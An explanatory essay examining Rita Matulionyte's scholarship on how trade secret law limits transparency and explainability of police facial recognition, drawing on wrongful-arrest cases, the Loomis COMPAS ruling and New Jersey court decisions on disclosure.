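# Rita Matulionyte on trade secrets and the explainability of facial recognition

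## What is the dispute over secrecy in facial recognition, and what has Matulionyte written on it?

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares images of faces to confirm or find out who someone is. Police forces use it to look for suspects and missing people, and they usually get it from private companies. These companies keep much of the technical detail secret because a rival could use it to build the same product. Others have reasons to want that detail, including researchers who suspect that the software errs more often on some groups' faces, expert witnesses in trials, and police forces deciding whether to buy the software. Trade secret law protects the companies' interest in secrecy. The dispute is about how far it should do so when the customer is the state and a wrong match can get someone arrested.

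Rita Matulionyte, who teaches intellectual property and technology law at Macquarie University in Sydney, has written and spoken about this since 2021. Her most thorough discussion of it is a 2024 book chapter.

Seven out of ten governments in the 100 most populated countries were using facial recognition on a large scale, according to research cited in Matulionyte's *Transparency of Facial Recognition Technology and Trade Secrets* (2024). The campaign group Privacy International (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned around a million faces between January and May 2025. Source code and training data are what companies guard most closely, and Biometric Update's *Civil liberties network calls for radical transparency in police use* reports that a network of human rights organisations called on police in March 2025 to disclose both for their systems.

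### How a face-matching system works

The software first finds the faces in an image, cuts each one out and aligns it, as the computer scientist Ali Akbari explains in *Facial Recognition Technologies 101*, a chapter in the same 2024 handbook as Matulionyte's. In one-to-one matching, or verification, it then compares the face with a single earlier photo, as a border gate does with a traveller's face and passport. In one-to-many matching, or identification, it searches a database, such as a file of mugshots, to find out who the person is.

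Police searches are typically one-to-many, meaning that they compare one face image, the probe picture, with a set of images called the watch list. The watch list normally holds images of suspects, convicted people and missing persons. Live FRT takes probe pictures of people as they pass a camera, while retrospective FRT uses a stored image, such as a still from a shop's security footage.

The matching engine compares two face images and produces a similarity score. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. A lower threshold flags more of the people police are looking for, but also more strangers.

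A longer watch list also produces more false alerts. Suppose (these figures are invented) that an engine wrongly scores two different people above the threshold once in a million comparisons. That rate is excellent for a passport gate, but with a watch list of 10,000 images, each passer-by goes through 10,000 comparisons. Since 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01, about one innocent passer-by in a hundred sets off a false alert. Akbari warns that a product that does well at one-to-one checks may not do as well in a search of a criminal database, and that some buyers lack the AI literacy to choose properly. A vendor's single accuracy figure is therefore of little use without details of how the company tested the system, at what threshold and on whose faces.

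A system may also involve more than one company. In Akbari's example of a system for police checks, a research centre publishes the algorithm, a technology firm builds it into a matching engine, and another company supplies the training data. A third firm adds databases and a user interface, and works with the police department to test and configure the system. So "the vendor" may be three firms, each with its own secrets, although the algorithm itself is public.

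The published paper would not contain the results of training. Modern FRT uses deep neural networks, which store what they have learned as numerical weights. Akbari reports 140 million parameters for the first experimental network in FaceNet, a well-known face recognition system. The weights and the photographs used to train them are expensive to produce and easy to copy.

### What makes information a trade secret

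A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder keeps secret. Hrdy (2025) writes in *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence* that the law protects it against improper use or disclosure by others. Unlike a patent, a trade secret doesn't let its holder stop someone who arrived at the same invention independently.

AI companies like trade secret protection, mostly for practical reasons. Unlike a patent, a trade secret doesn't require an application or publication of the invention, though keeping it secret may be costly. It can cover any element of an AI system that meets the two conditions for protection. Matulionyte lists what might qualify in facial recognition technology: the architecture of the algorithm, its parameters and weights, the source code, the data and methods for training and validation, and the settings, methods and outcomes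 of real-life tests. Courts have accepted parts of this list. In *LivePerson v. 24/7 Customer* (2015), a federal court in New York found AI-based algorithms eligible for protection.

Matulionyte says only that these things *could* be trade secrets. She is right to be cautious, because a company can keep a document secret without a court ever agreeing that its contents qualify. Test outcomes look like the most doubtful item on the list. A rival could copy a product from its weights, but it is harder to see what a rival could build from learning that the product did badly in poor light. The company still has an obvious commercial reason to hide that result.

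Trade secret protection has limits. Someone who lawfully obtains a product may generally reverse engineer it and use what they learn. Protection against disclosure by third parties is also weak, as Matulionyte mentions in passing. Neither limit helps an outside researcher much, because reverse engineering a police system requires access to it, and a leak requires a willing insider.

Secrecy is only part of the reason outsiders cannot understand these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, Villasenor notes that AI systems can operate in ways their own designers do not fully understand, but argues that designers should still be able to hold trade secret rights in such algorithms.

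### Transparency and explainability

Matulionyte distinguishes two things outsiders might ask for, AI transparency and AI explainability, and acknowledges that neither term has an agreed definition. She uses AI transparency to mean a requirement to provide information about the AI model, its algorithm and its data. This information can be as general as the fact that AI is in use, or as specific as the parameters and the details of training, validation and testing. It does not include how the system generates its decisions, which falls under AI explainability. She defines explainability in "a narrow technical way" as an explanation of how the system functions and how it generates a particular output. Such explanations normally come from explainable AI (XAI) techniques, which can be global, explaining the features of the whole model, or local, explaining a single output.

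For example, a live camera outside a railway station might photograph a man whose face the system scores at 0.82 against a watch list image of a wanted burglar. The threshold is 0.80, so an officer stops him. Transparency would cover the camera's use of FRT, the software's accuracy rates, the faces in its training data, the tests behind it and, in the most extreme case, its weights. None of that would show why the man's face scored 0.82. A local explanation might, for instance by shading the areas around the eyes and jaw that raised the score. A global explanation would describe what the model relies on across all faces.

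Even the shaded picture could mislead him. Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol's Innovation Lab write in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* that no currently known method of explainable AI is guaranteed to fully reflect how a model works.

Matulionyte distinguishes the two terms less clearly in use than in her definitions. Later in the chapter, she suggests that officers would benefit from "user-friendly explanations" of which watch list pictures resembled the probe picture and how accurate that match was. She classes this as transparency, along with the stopped man's demand to know why the police picked him out. Both concern one particular output, which by her definition sounds like explainability. In practice, she seems to use "explainability" for what XAI software generates and "transparency" for what a person can tell someone or hand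 over.

### From explainability to transparency

Before she drew this distinction, Matulionyte contributed on 23 September 2021 to a meeting of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and related rights. WIPO's *List of Interventions* (2021) names her under that day's panel, "Data in the current IP system".

Her short 2021 statement to the *4th Session of the WIPO Conversation on IP and Frontier Technologies* does not mention facial recognition. She argued that people who want to know how algorithms decide, and whether the decisions are fair, might need the parameters and training data, which trade secrets often protect. Her example was COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. She said secrecy had kept a defendant from learning how the algorithm reached its decision, what parameters it used and what data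 lay behind it. She treated these as a single complaint, but her 2024 definitions would put the first under explainability and the other two under transparency.

The rest of the statement was about copyright. Companies often keep training data confidential, so authors cannot find out that a model was trained on their books. Matulionyte cited Google's use of 11,000 novels from the Smashwords website to train its Assistant, which the authors were "lucky enough" to find out about. She proposed no remedy for either problem and asked WIPO's members for a more in-depth discussion.

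Within weeks, Matulionyte extended her work to policing, presenting a workshop paper with Ambreen Hanif in October 2021 titled *A call for more explainable AI in law enforcement* (Matulionyte and Hanif, 2021). Her staff page at a Lithuanian law institute, *Dr Rita Matulionyte*, also lists a talk in Sydney at the end of November titled "AI Explainability Principle v Trade Secrets".

Matulionyte (2022) had a working-paper version of *Reconciling Trade Secrets and Explainable AI* ready by 30 November 2021, and the *European Intellectual Property Review* published the article early in its 2022 volume. The article takes facial recognition technology as its case study and asks when trade secret protection is likely to conflict with the explainability principle, and how to address the conflict. This is a better question than the one she had earlier put to WIPO, because it leaves open the possibility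 that some situations involve no conflict.

Also in 2022, she and Tatiana Aranovich again weighed trade secrets against explainability in "Trade secrets versus the AI explainability principle", a chapter in the *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence*.

In *Increasing transparency around facial recognition technologies in law enforcement*, Matulionyte (2023) asks how much transparency different uses of FRT require and what prevents it. The article appeared online on 30 August 2023 and in print in 2024. It looks beyond trade secrets to organisational, technical, legal and operational barriers, and works towards a model framework for police disclosure.

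In her 2024 chapter, Matulionyte returns to trade secrets with a narrower focus. She asks to what extent they are a barrier to transparent and explainable FRT, mainly in policing, and whether current trade secret law offers any solution. She draws partly on thirty-two interviews with police, officials, NGO staff and technical and legal experts. The chapter was published on 28 March 2024 in a Cambridge handbook she edited with Monika Zalnieriute, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales. In *Facial Recognition in the Modern State*, Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024) trace the handbook's chapters to a September 2022 conference, so the turn towards transparency may predate the 2023 article.

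A few pages into the chapter, Matulionyte drops explainability from the inquiry. She argues that few of the people involved need XAI explanations, that most would lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and that the techniques have quality problems. She also considers the explanations unlikely to conflict with trade secrets, because they disclose little confidential information and anything the system shows its end users is by nature not secret.

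The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because a vendor can bind police users to confidentiality, and information shared in confidence can remain a trade secret. The point about volume is stronger. A shaded picture of one face reveals very little to a competitor compared with the training data and the weights, which reveal most of the product. If that is right, the obstacle to explaining FRT is mainly technical, as she says in a footnote, and reforming trade secret law would do little to remove it.

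She also reports that some interviewees think users need no explanation when FRT is used for identification, since an officer can easily double-check the match. That safeguard works only if someone does the check. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* describes a case in which nobody did. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, was named as a match when a bank investigator ran security footage through a facial recognition system. Maryland police obtained arrest warrants without anyone checking whether she could have been there. She had never been to Maryland, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped. An XAI explanation might not have helped her.

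Since 2024 Matulionyte has published on other subjects. In November 2026 her Macquarie University profile showed five recent works, on medical AI, copyright, authorship, inventorship and neurosurgery, and none on trade secrets in facial recognition. Two of them return to earlier topics. An August 2026 article on data transparency and copyright, judging by its title, returns to the subject of the second half of the WIPO statement. The other concerns medicine and shares its main title with work she and Aranovich presented at a conference in December 2025. In *Transparency Fallacy*, Aranovich and Matulionyte (2025) define transparency more loosely, as clear and accessible information about AI technologies, and ask what type and level of transparency clinicians need for it to achieve its goals.

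In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* (2026), Keller and Aplin considered the proposal to exclude areas of major public interest from trade secret protection altogether. They argued that such exclusions would probably be uncertain, too broad and ineffective.

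## Who needs to know what about police facial recognition?

Matulionyte's chapter draws on thirty-two online interviews, held between October 2021 and March 2022, with police officers, government representatives, NGO representatives, IT experts and legal experts from Europe, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. She uses the interviews mainly to work out who needs what information about FRT.

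Matulionyte's six kinds of stakeholder include people wrongly matched by the software and professional auditors, but neither was a separate group among her interviewees. Some of the experts may have audited systems, but she doesn't say so. She also doesn't report how many interviewees each group contained or how many held a given view, and her footnotes cite only seven of the thirty-two. Both long quotations in this part of the chapter come from one IT expert, who makes sensible guesses about what other people would want to know, a wrongly refused visa applicant in one and an auditor in the other.

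### Six stakeholders and one wrong match

Matulionyte sorts stakeholders into three levels of need. A person's level depends mostly on how much technical detail they could use, not on how much they have at stake, so people whom police might arrest are at the lowest level. She later uses the levels to work out when trade secrets hinder explainability.

| Stakeholder | Need | Information |
|---|---|---|
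| People exposed to FRT | Low | Where, when and why police use it; its accuracy and effectiveness; legal safeguards; how to complain. After an adverse decision, the reason for it and the part FRT played |
| Officers using FRT | Low | How it works in general; types of training data; accuracy in different settings; proper use and limits; which watch list pictures resembled the probe picture, and how accurate that match is |
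| Certification and auditing bodies | High | Parameters; training and validation data, processes and methods; testing procedures and results |
| Court participants, especially experts | High | Similar technical information, to judge the quality of the system police used |
| Police authorities buying FRT | Varying | Without in-house expertise: industry standards met, independent certification, accuracy, results of real-life trials. With it: also training and validation datasets and testing information |
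| Public interest organisations | Varying | Without technical expertise: when, why and how much police use FRT, its accuracy, whether it leads to arrests or prevents crime, human rights impact assessments. With it: also parameters, weights, training and validation data |

All six could ask questions about a recent American case. Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, is suing three police agencies over his arrest in August 2024. The ACLU, which represents him, gives this account in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), so these are allegations. Police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos through a facial recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee picked his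 photo out of a line-up, and Jacksonville Beach police got a warrant. The prosecutor later dropped the charges.

Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives the similarity score as 93 percent. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office operates the system, which uses algorithms from the company Idemia.

Dillon needed to know that software had picked him out, from which image, and what other evidence police had against him, but he didn't need the source code. The officers didn't need it either, but they did need to know how well the system handles grainy stills, and that a similarity score of 93 percent doesn't mean a 93 percent chance that both pictures show the same man.

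The buyer is harder to identify. Matulionyte imagines a police authority that acquires a system and officers who use it. In the Florida case, one agency operated the system, another searched it and a third got the warrant. Even if Pinellas County had obtained every test result from Idemia, the results would have had to pass through another agency before reaching the officers who acted on the match.

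To find out whether Dillon's case was isolated or part of a pattern, an auditor would need the training, validation and testing information that vendors guard. A court expert in a criminal trial would have needed much the same information, but the case ended too early for one. The ACLU, the public interest organisation in this case, counts Dillon among 15 people known to have gone through this in the United States. Calculating a rate would require the number of searches and arrests, which is not technical information and which only police hold.

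Matulionyte says little about the judge who signs the warrant. She lists "court participants" but writes almost entirely about experts. According to the ACLU, police didn't tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, or that a search of licence plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* describes a Louisiana case in which the affidavits behind the warrants for a man named Reid cited "a credible source" and never mentioned facial recognition.

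A federal judge in Kentucky considered this problem in November 2026, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, allegedly based on a face match alone. The judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Vizcay Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case is at an early stage. A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant needs a few plain sentences about how the suspect was identified, and it is hard to see how a trade secret would prevent a detective from writing them.

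### Who could use an explanation?

Matulionyte sets XAI aside partly because she thinks few people could use its output. She makes exceptions for auditors, developers and NGOs with more expertise, who might use it to look for bias or errors.

In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) of NIST, the American standards institute, argue that a system should fit its explanations to each group of users. An officer deciding whether to bring someone in for questioning needs very little explanation. A detective building a case for an arrest needs more, a jury needs a non-technical account of how the system performs in similar situations, and a convict preparing an appeal may want every detail.

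Matulionyte rates affected people's need for information as low because they couldn't interpret technical information. This reasoning doesn't fit someone facing prison well, since they can hire a person who can interpret it. Her scheme includes that person only as a court expert.

Explanations may also become easier to read. *VerLM* (2026) introduces a model that compares two face images and describes their differences in ordinary language, which an officer could follow without training. But a language model wrote the training examples from captions of the images, and human annotators checked them, so the descriptions probably fit the faces but may not reflect how the system reached its answer. Phillips and Przybocki had already warned about plausible explanations that don't describe the system's actual reasoning.

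Matulionyte's argument about reliability is stronger. She cites technical papers from 2018 to 2020 and an IT expert who wondered whether anyone would ever be able to explain these systems. Newer research mostly supports her. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reviews the general problems with saliency maps, the shaded pictures that XAI techniques produce for images. Some methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters, a serious flaw in something meant to explain the model. In one benchmark, several did about as well as a random ranking of the image's features. Later work found that the way researchers blank out parts of an image can distort such tests, so it's hard to know how unreliable the maps are.

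*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the regions that a map marks as important and track how the output changes. In 2020, Phillips and Przybocki knew of no performance measures for explanations, so these tests are progress. But the closest competing method needed 2,260 passes through the model to produce one map, and the tests covered one-to-one verification, while police searches are mostly one-to-many. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) identified no earlier work that used saliency maps to explain one-to-many searches, and proposed one map for each top candidate. If each map took 2,260 passes, a list of fifty candidates would require 113,000.

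Even a faithful saliency map might not help much. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that these maps often highlight the important regions of a face but don't provide an explanation that users or forensic analysts could understand. If forensic analysts struggle, Matulionyte is probably right about patrol officers.

Some legal scholars would still reject her priorities. Pavlidis (2024), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, argues that explainability matters more than transparency and that without it authorities cannot ensure compliance with the law. This seems too strong for face matching. An authority can run an engine on thousands of image pairs that it already knows do or don't match, then count the errors by image quality and demographic group. That wouldn't reveal why the engine fails, but it would be enough to reject a bad product.

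Matulionyte's point that an explanation shown to users is no longer secret also assumes that users see it. In an example from Phillips and Przybocki, a company phone unlocks when it recognises a face, and the system stores the explanation for a later security audit without showing it to the user. A police system could do the same, though a stored explanation would be no more useful to a rival than a displayed one.

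### Can an officer check the match by eye?

The least supported claim in the chapter is that an officer can easily double-check a match. Matulionyte attributes it to "some interviewees", but the footnote cites only one, who worked for an NGO.

We can't tell from fifteen known wrongful arrests how often human checks fail, because nobody counts the false matches that officers catch. But the arrests suggest why checking a match is harder than it sounds. A search returns the faces in the database that look most like the suspect's, so an innocent person on the list will often be a lookalike. This also makes the next check, a witness identification, unreliable. Dillon's lawyers argue that the witness in his case had to choose between a lookalike and random filler photos.

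In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) recruited 156 adults in the United States online and excluded seven who guessed the purpose of the study, leaving 149. In each of two tasks, participants saw a picture of a real suspect next to three candidates whom a facial recognition program had supposedly found. All three candidates were presumably innocent, and participants could answer "none of them", but 74% picked someone in one task and 57% did in the other.

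The first task randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar, but the scores didn't affect whom they picked. The second task randomly described one man as having past convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. The man described as having convictions received 51% of the wrong identifications, when an even split would have given him a third.

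The participants were lay people, and only 21 of them made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check, so carelessness may have inflated the main figures. But Stewart and Kukucka also cite studies in which professional facial examiners erred about 30% of the time on simulated searches, using better images than police usually have. They add that only 5% of the FBI agents who used FRT had completed formal training in it.

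Matulionyte suggested showing officers how accurate the particular match was. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Seventy-five people judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person, with the software's answer on screen and, half the time, a similarity percentage as well. The percentage improved their performance by about 1%. It didn't help at all when the software was wrong, which is when an innocent person needs it to. In another of their experiments, people misled by the software did worse than people without any software, though part of the reason may be that the pairs software gets wrong are also hard for humans.

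Adding a human can lower accuracy. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier work in which people working with a face matching system did worse than the system alone, because they often overturned its correct decisions and missed its errors. Officers at a live camera also have only seconds to decide. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that the software was most useful to people under the greatest time pressure, but that they tended to follow its label even when it was wrong.

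Careful visual comparison sometimes clears an innocent suspect. In the Louisiana case, the sheriff's office withdrew its warrants after Reid's lawyer pointed out physical differences between Reid and the man in the video, though the lawyer had every reason to look for them. The charges against Osorio were dropped because he showed that he had not been at the bank. Dillon's best evidence also concerned where he lived and where his car had been. Osorio's and Dillon's cases suggest that an innocent suspect mostly needs ordinary detective work.

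A rule requiring that work may not be enough. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department already treated face matches only as leads. So Matulionyte's reason for thinking officers need no XAI is poor, but her conclusion may well be right, because no saliency map could have shown officers that Dillon lived five hours away.

### What Australian experts would add

*Typology of transparency as best practice* (Bernot, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a second opinion on Matulionyte's scheme. The researchers interviewed 30 experts from the technology industry, policy and academia in Australia between April 2022 and March 2023, starting the month after Matulionyte's interviews ended. Their sample, like hers, had no group of people who had been wrongly matched. They also had trouble recruiting police and companies, some of whom stopped replying.

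They distinguish five kinds of transparency. Technical transparency covers the algorithm's design and training data, while functional transparency covers its error rates and behaviour, including across demographic groups. Procedural transparency covers the legal basis for using FRT, who is responsible for it, and any audits or impact assessments. Public transparency means telling people where and why FRT is used on them, how long their data will be kept and what rights they have. Contextual transparency means justifying the use of FRT in a particular place, with evidence that local people had a say.

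Much of this fits Matulionyte's table, since both schemes match information to its audience and reserve technical detail for people who can examine it. The experience of one Australian interviewee, who helped design the automated border gates, also supports this approach. The gates let his family through but stop him, and although he roughly understands why, he can't tell whether it amounts to discrimination. If a developer can't tell from his own case, source code would do little for an ordinary traveller, though error rates for people like the developer might help.

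Sometimes those rates don't exist. Bernot and colleagues found no official figures on how accurately FRT recognises First Nations Australians, a group heavily over-represented in the criminal justice system. A federal employee told them that the government relies on anecdotal reports from users, partly because Australia has not always kept the data needed for testing. Matulionyte's scheme doesn't address this gap because it is about who should receive information that somebody already has, and the figures would still be missing if vendors waived all their trade secrets.

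Police buyers without technical staff face a similar difficulty. Matulionyte expects them to ask whether a product meets industry standards and has been independently certified. One of the Australian technical experts said that good testing standards exist but that nobody has to follow them.

The five kinds also allow for privacy regulators, whom Matulionyte mentions in her introduction as supervisory authorities but leaves out of her six stakeholders. In mid-2026, police in Western Australia began a live trial with NEC technology on a marked van. Biometric Update's *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* reports that the state's information commissioner welcomed the force's work on privacy risks so far but said police had not invited the office to any formal consultation. Passers-by could see the van, but the regulator needed a chance to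 question the plan, which signage does not provide.

Contextual transparency goes furthest beyond Matulionyte's account because it raises the question of whether to use FRT at all. Several interviewees complained that public consultations were a formality. Her lists would let citizens learn a lot about a system that police had already decided to use.

Matulionyte acknowledges that telling people about police FRT could also do harm. People who learn that police use it where public gatherings take place might stay away, giving up some freedom of speech and association. Her source is again a single NGO representative, and she doesn't estimate how many people would be deterred, although two of the Australian policy experts raised the same fear. The information most likely to deter protesters is where, when and why police use the cameras, which she thinks everyone exposed to them should know.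 She doesn't resolve this conflict, and asks only that it be considered when deciding how much to disclose. But secrecy is a poor way to protect protesters, because it works only until the first arrest reveals the cameras, and until then it denies people the chance to object to them.

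## When do trade secrets block access, and can trade secret law open it?

Matulionyte's list of possible trade secrets covers only the technical side of a facial recognition system, from the algorithm's architecture to the outcomes of real-life tests. The location of a police camera isn't a trade secret, because a rival company couldn't use it, though it may be a government secret. Matulionyte cites one interview, with an IT expert, for her claim that developers see everything on the list as valuable and keep it secret.

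A company's belief that something is a trade secret doesn't make it one. In a footnote, Matulionyte borrows a distinction from the legal scholars Sharon Sandeen and Tanya Aplin between "factual" trade secrets, which a company keeps to itself, and "legal" ones, which the law would protect. She accepts that some items on her list may be only factual trade secrets, but doesn't say which.

To claim a trade secret under Australian law, the owner must identify the information specifically and must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide by an Australian law firm. Information in a manual that anyone may read doesn't qualify. A vendor that calls its whole product "proprietary" would therefore lose in court. But a vendor can decline to send a file without going to court, so information that doesn't legally qualify as a trade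 secret can be as hard to obtain as information that does.

### Three kinds of conflict

Matulionyte sorts requests for information into three classes. In the first, people exposed to FRT want to know where and why police use it, and officers want to know roughly how it works and when to rely on it. She thinks this information is generally public and has no independent commercial value, so trade secret law doesn't protect it.

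Accuracy rates don't fit neatly into this class. Matulionyte says officers can have them without any conflict, but she also lists test outcomes as possible secrets, and an accuracy rate is a test outcome. A vendor will readily advertise its best figure, but it might prefer to keep secret the figure for grainy stills from a restaurant camera, which the officers in the Dillon case needed.

The second class, nominal conflict, covers auditors, certification bodies and court experts. They need parameters, training data and test data, which are probably trade secrets. Matulionyte calls the conflict nominal because auditors normally owe the vendor confidentiality and courts have procedures for keeping secrets from the public. She considers the problem solved and does not examine it further.

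Matulionyte's third class, actual conflict, covers police authorities buying facial recognition technology and public interest organisations examining it. Both may need technical information, and she finds that neither has an adequate way to get it.

Police forces can negotiate for access in the purchase contract. Matulionyte doubts that this always works, because a force may lack good legal advice or bargaining power, or may not know what to ask for when the technology is new. The force may also need information years after signing, when the software changes or a case goes wrong. A government representative told her that agencies had already struggled to get confidential information about AI tools they had bought.

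NGOs and researchers can file freedom of information requests, but these laws generally exempt trade secrets. Australia's federal act also exempts other "commercially valuable information", as Gilbert + Tobin note, so an NGO could be refused a file even if it proved the file was not a trade secret. The act covers only information the government holds. If police bought a system under a weak contract and never obtained the training data, they have none to release to the NGO.

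Trade secret law itself does little to keep a police buyer from seeing a vendor's test data. The law lets a vendor show the data to a customer in confidence, and a police force can sign a confidentiality agreement as easily as an auditor can. But the force has no way to make the vendor hand the data over, and auditors often don't either. Matulionyte notes that the draft EU AI Act required certification of high-risk AI and that other jurisdictions did not yet do so. Where certification is voluntary, a vendor that doesn't want to answer an auditor's questions can go without it.

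Courts can compel people to produce documents, so they should be the best case for the nominal class. The only court rule Matulionyte cites, a New South Wales statute, lets judges suppress publication. This can stop a secret from spreading beyond the courtroom, but it doesn't compel anyone to disclose the secret to the court.

### What happened to Eric Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending, and he was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The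 judge cited them anyway when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences with six years of initial confinement.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, argued on his behalf that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitles defendants to see and answer the information behind their sentences. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how the software had produced his scores. He also objected that COMPAS took gender into account and judged him by group data. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know which state's population the software had compared him with.

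In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis without a dissent. On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions and answers, and that he could dispute the resulting scores. The judge had seen the same report as he had. But the court held that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and that any report containing one must warn the judge of four problems. The first is that the company's proprietary claims have prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

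The court's point about inputs doesn't answer the complaint, because Loomis could confirm that he had twelve earlier arrests but not whether the formula gave them too much weight. With a warning, the next judge knows that information is missing but still doesn't have it.

Loomis's motion asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the court answered his secrecy argument by pointing to what he could already check, without relying on a privilege. Matulionyte described the case differently at WIPO in 2021, saying that the defendant asked for the algorithm's parameters and the court refused because of "trade secret privilege".

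Matulionyte describes *Loomis* more carefully in her 2024 chapter. She no longer mentions the privilege, calls the case "the example often used" and says only that Loomis was denied the parameters "owing to trade secrets". This is closer to what happened, since Northpointe's secrecy did keep the weighting from him. She then argues that the answer is "more nuanced", because secrecy blocks some people and not others, but she never places the case in her own scheme. Court experts belong to the nominal class, yet Loomis's expert had to testify without information that, under her scheme, he could have obtained.

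### Two New Jersey cases on facial recognition

*Loomis* concerned sentencing, where Wisconsin's rules of evidence don't apply. A defendant awaiting trial can usually demand more from the prosecution, and New Jersey courts have twice considered how this applies to FRT.

The first case began with an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. A state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match", and two shop employees picked out his photo. His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the probe picture with any edits, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two of them: the matched photo with its score, and the list of candidates.

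In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), three judges of the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division ordered the prosecution to provide the other eleven, including the source code. They reasoned that Arteaga needed them to test the software's reliability, challenge the investigation and look for other suspects. The trial judge could use a protective order to limit who saw the material. Matulionyte expects a nominal conflict to end this way. The prosecution had argued that Arteaga should subpoena the information himself, not that it was proprietary.

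The order did him little good. Prosecutors said they couldn't provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, Arteaga pleaded guilty to get home to his children. The head of the public defender's forensic science unit told the outlet that other defendants weren't getting the material either. Some vendors make their customers sign non-disclosure agreements, which are unlikely to help defendants get access, but the out-of-state match seems to have been the bigger obstacle in Arteaga's case.

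The second case reached the state's highest court. Police investigating a 2021 murder in Jersey City showed street footage to an informant, who had not seen the shooting. The informant identified one man by a nickname and an Instagram account. An officer ran the account's profile picture through FRT. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth of ten candidates, and the top five results of another were all pictures of him. No witness identified him as the shooter. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same thirteen items as in *Arteaga*.

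In *State v. Tybear Miles*, decided on 24 June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat the thirteen items as an automatic checklist and divided the material in two. Prosecutors must disclose basic information about the tool, such as its name, maker, version, performance metrics and database. They must also disclose how police used it, including the probe picture, any edits and the matches. The court expects defendants to need at least this much in most cases.

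The court reversed the order for source code and other proprietary information, though Miles may ask again. The test comes from an earlier case about DNA software, *State v. Pickett*. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need", and the judge weighs how specific the request is, what expert support it has, and whether a protective order could safeguard the secret. Arteaga had filed a detailed expert declaration. The court found the record in Miles's case insufficient, and his lawyer said he didn't know how helpful the source code would be.

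Starting with the basic information makes sense because it takes little effort to produce, and error rates and an edited probe picture are probably more useful to most defendants than thousands of lines of code. The second stage is harder for the defence, which has to explain why it needs something it has never seen and may have to pay an expert to do so.

The ACLU of New Jersey called the decision a major victory and "one of the first state high court rulings of its kind". A spokesperson for the state's attorney general also welcomed it, because defendants would not automatically get burdensome proprietary information, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology* (2026).

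Miles may still face the same problem as Arteaga. The officer used a system run for a drug task force that spans New Jersey and New York, and the state police found no record of the search. An ACLU lawyer quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said it was still unclear which agency was responsible for the system. The court left the trial judge to choose a remedy if prosecutors fail to produce the basic information.

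Matulionyte published her chapter before *Miles*, but *Arteaga* was already available and would have tested her second class better than *Loomis*. The New Jersey rulings support her on one point, since a protective order can reconcile a trial with a trade secret. But "nominal" understates a conflict that left Arteaga without the material. The rulings also help only people facing prosecution. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, asks what they leave for "the rest of us". An NGO that suspects the software of bias, for example, has no trial in which to demand disclosure.

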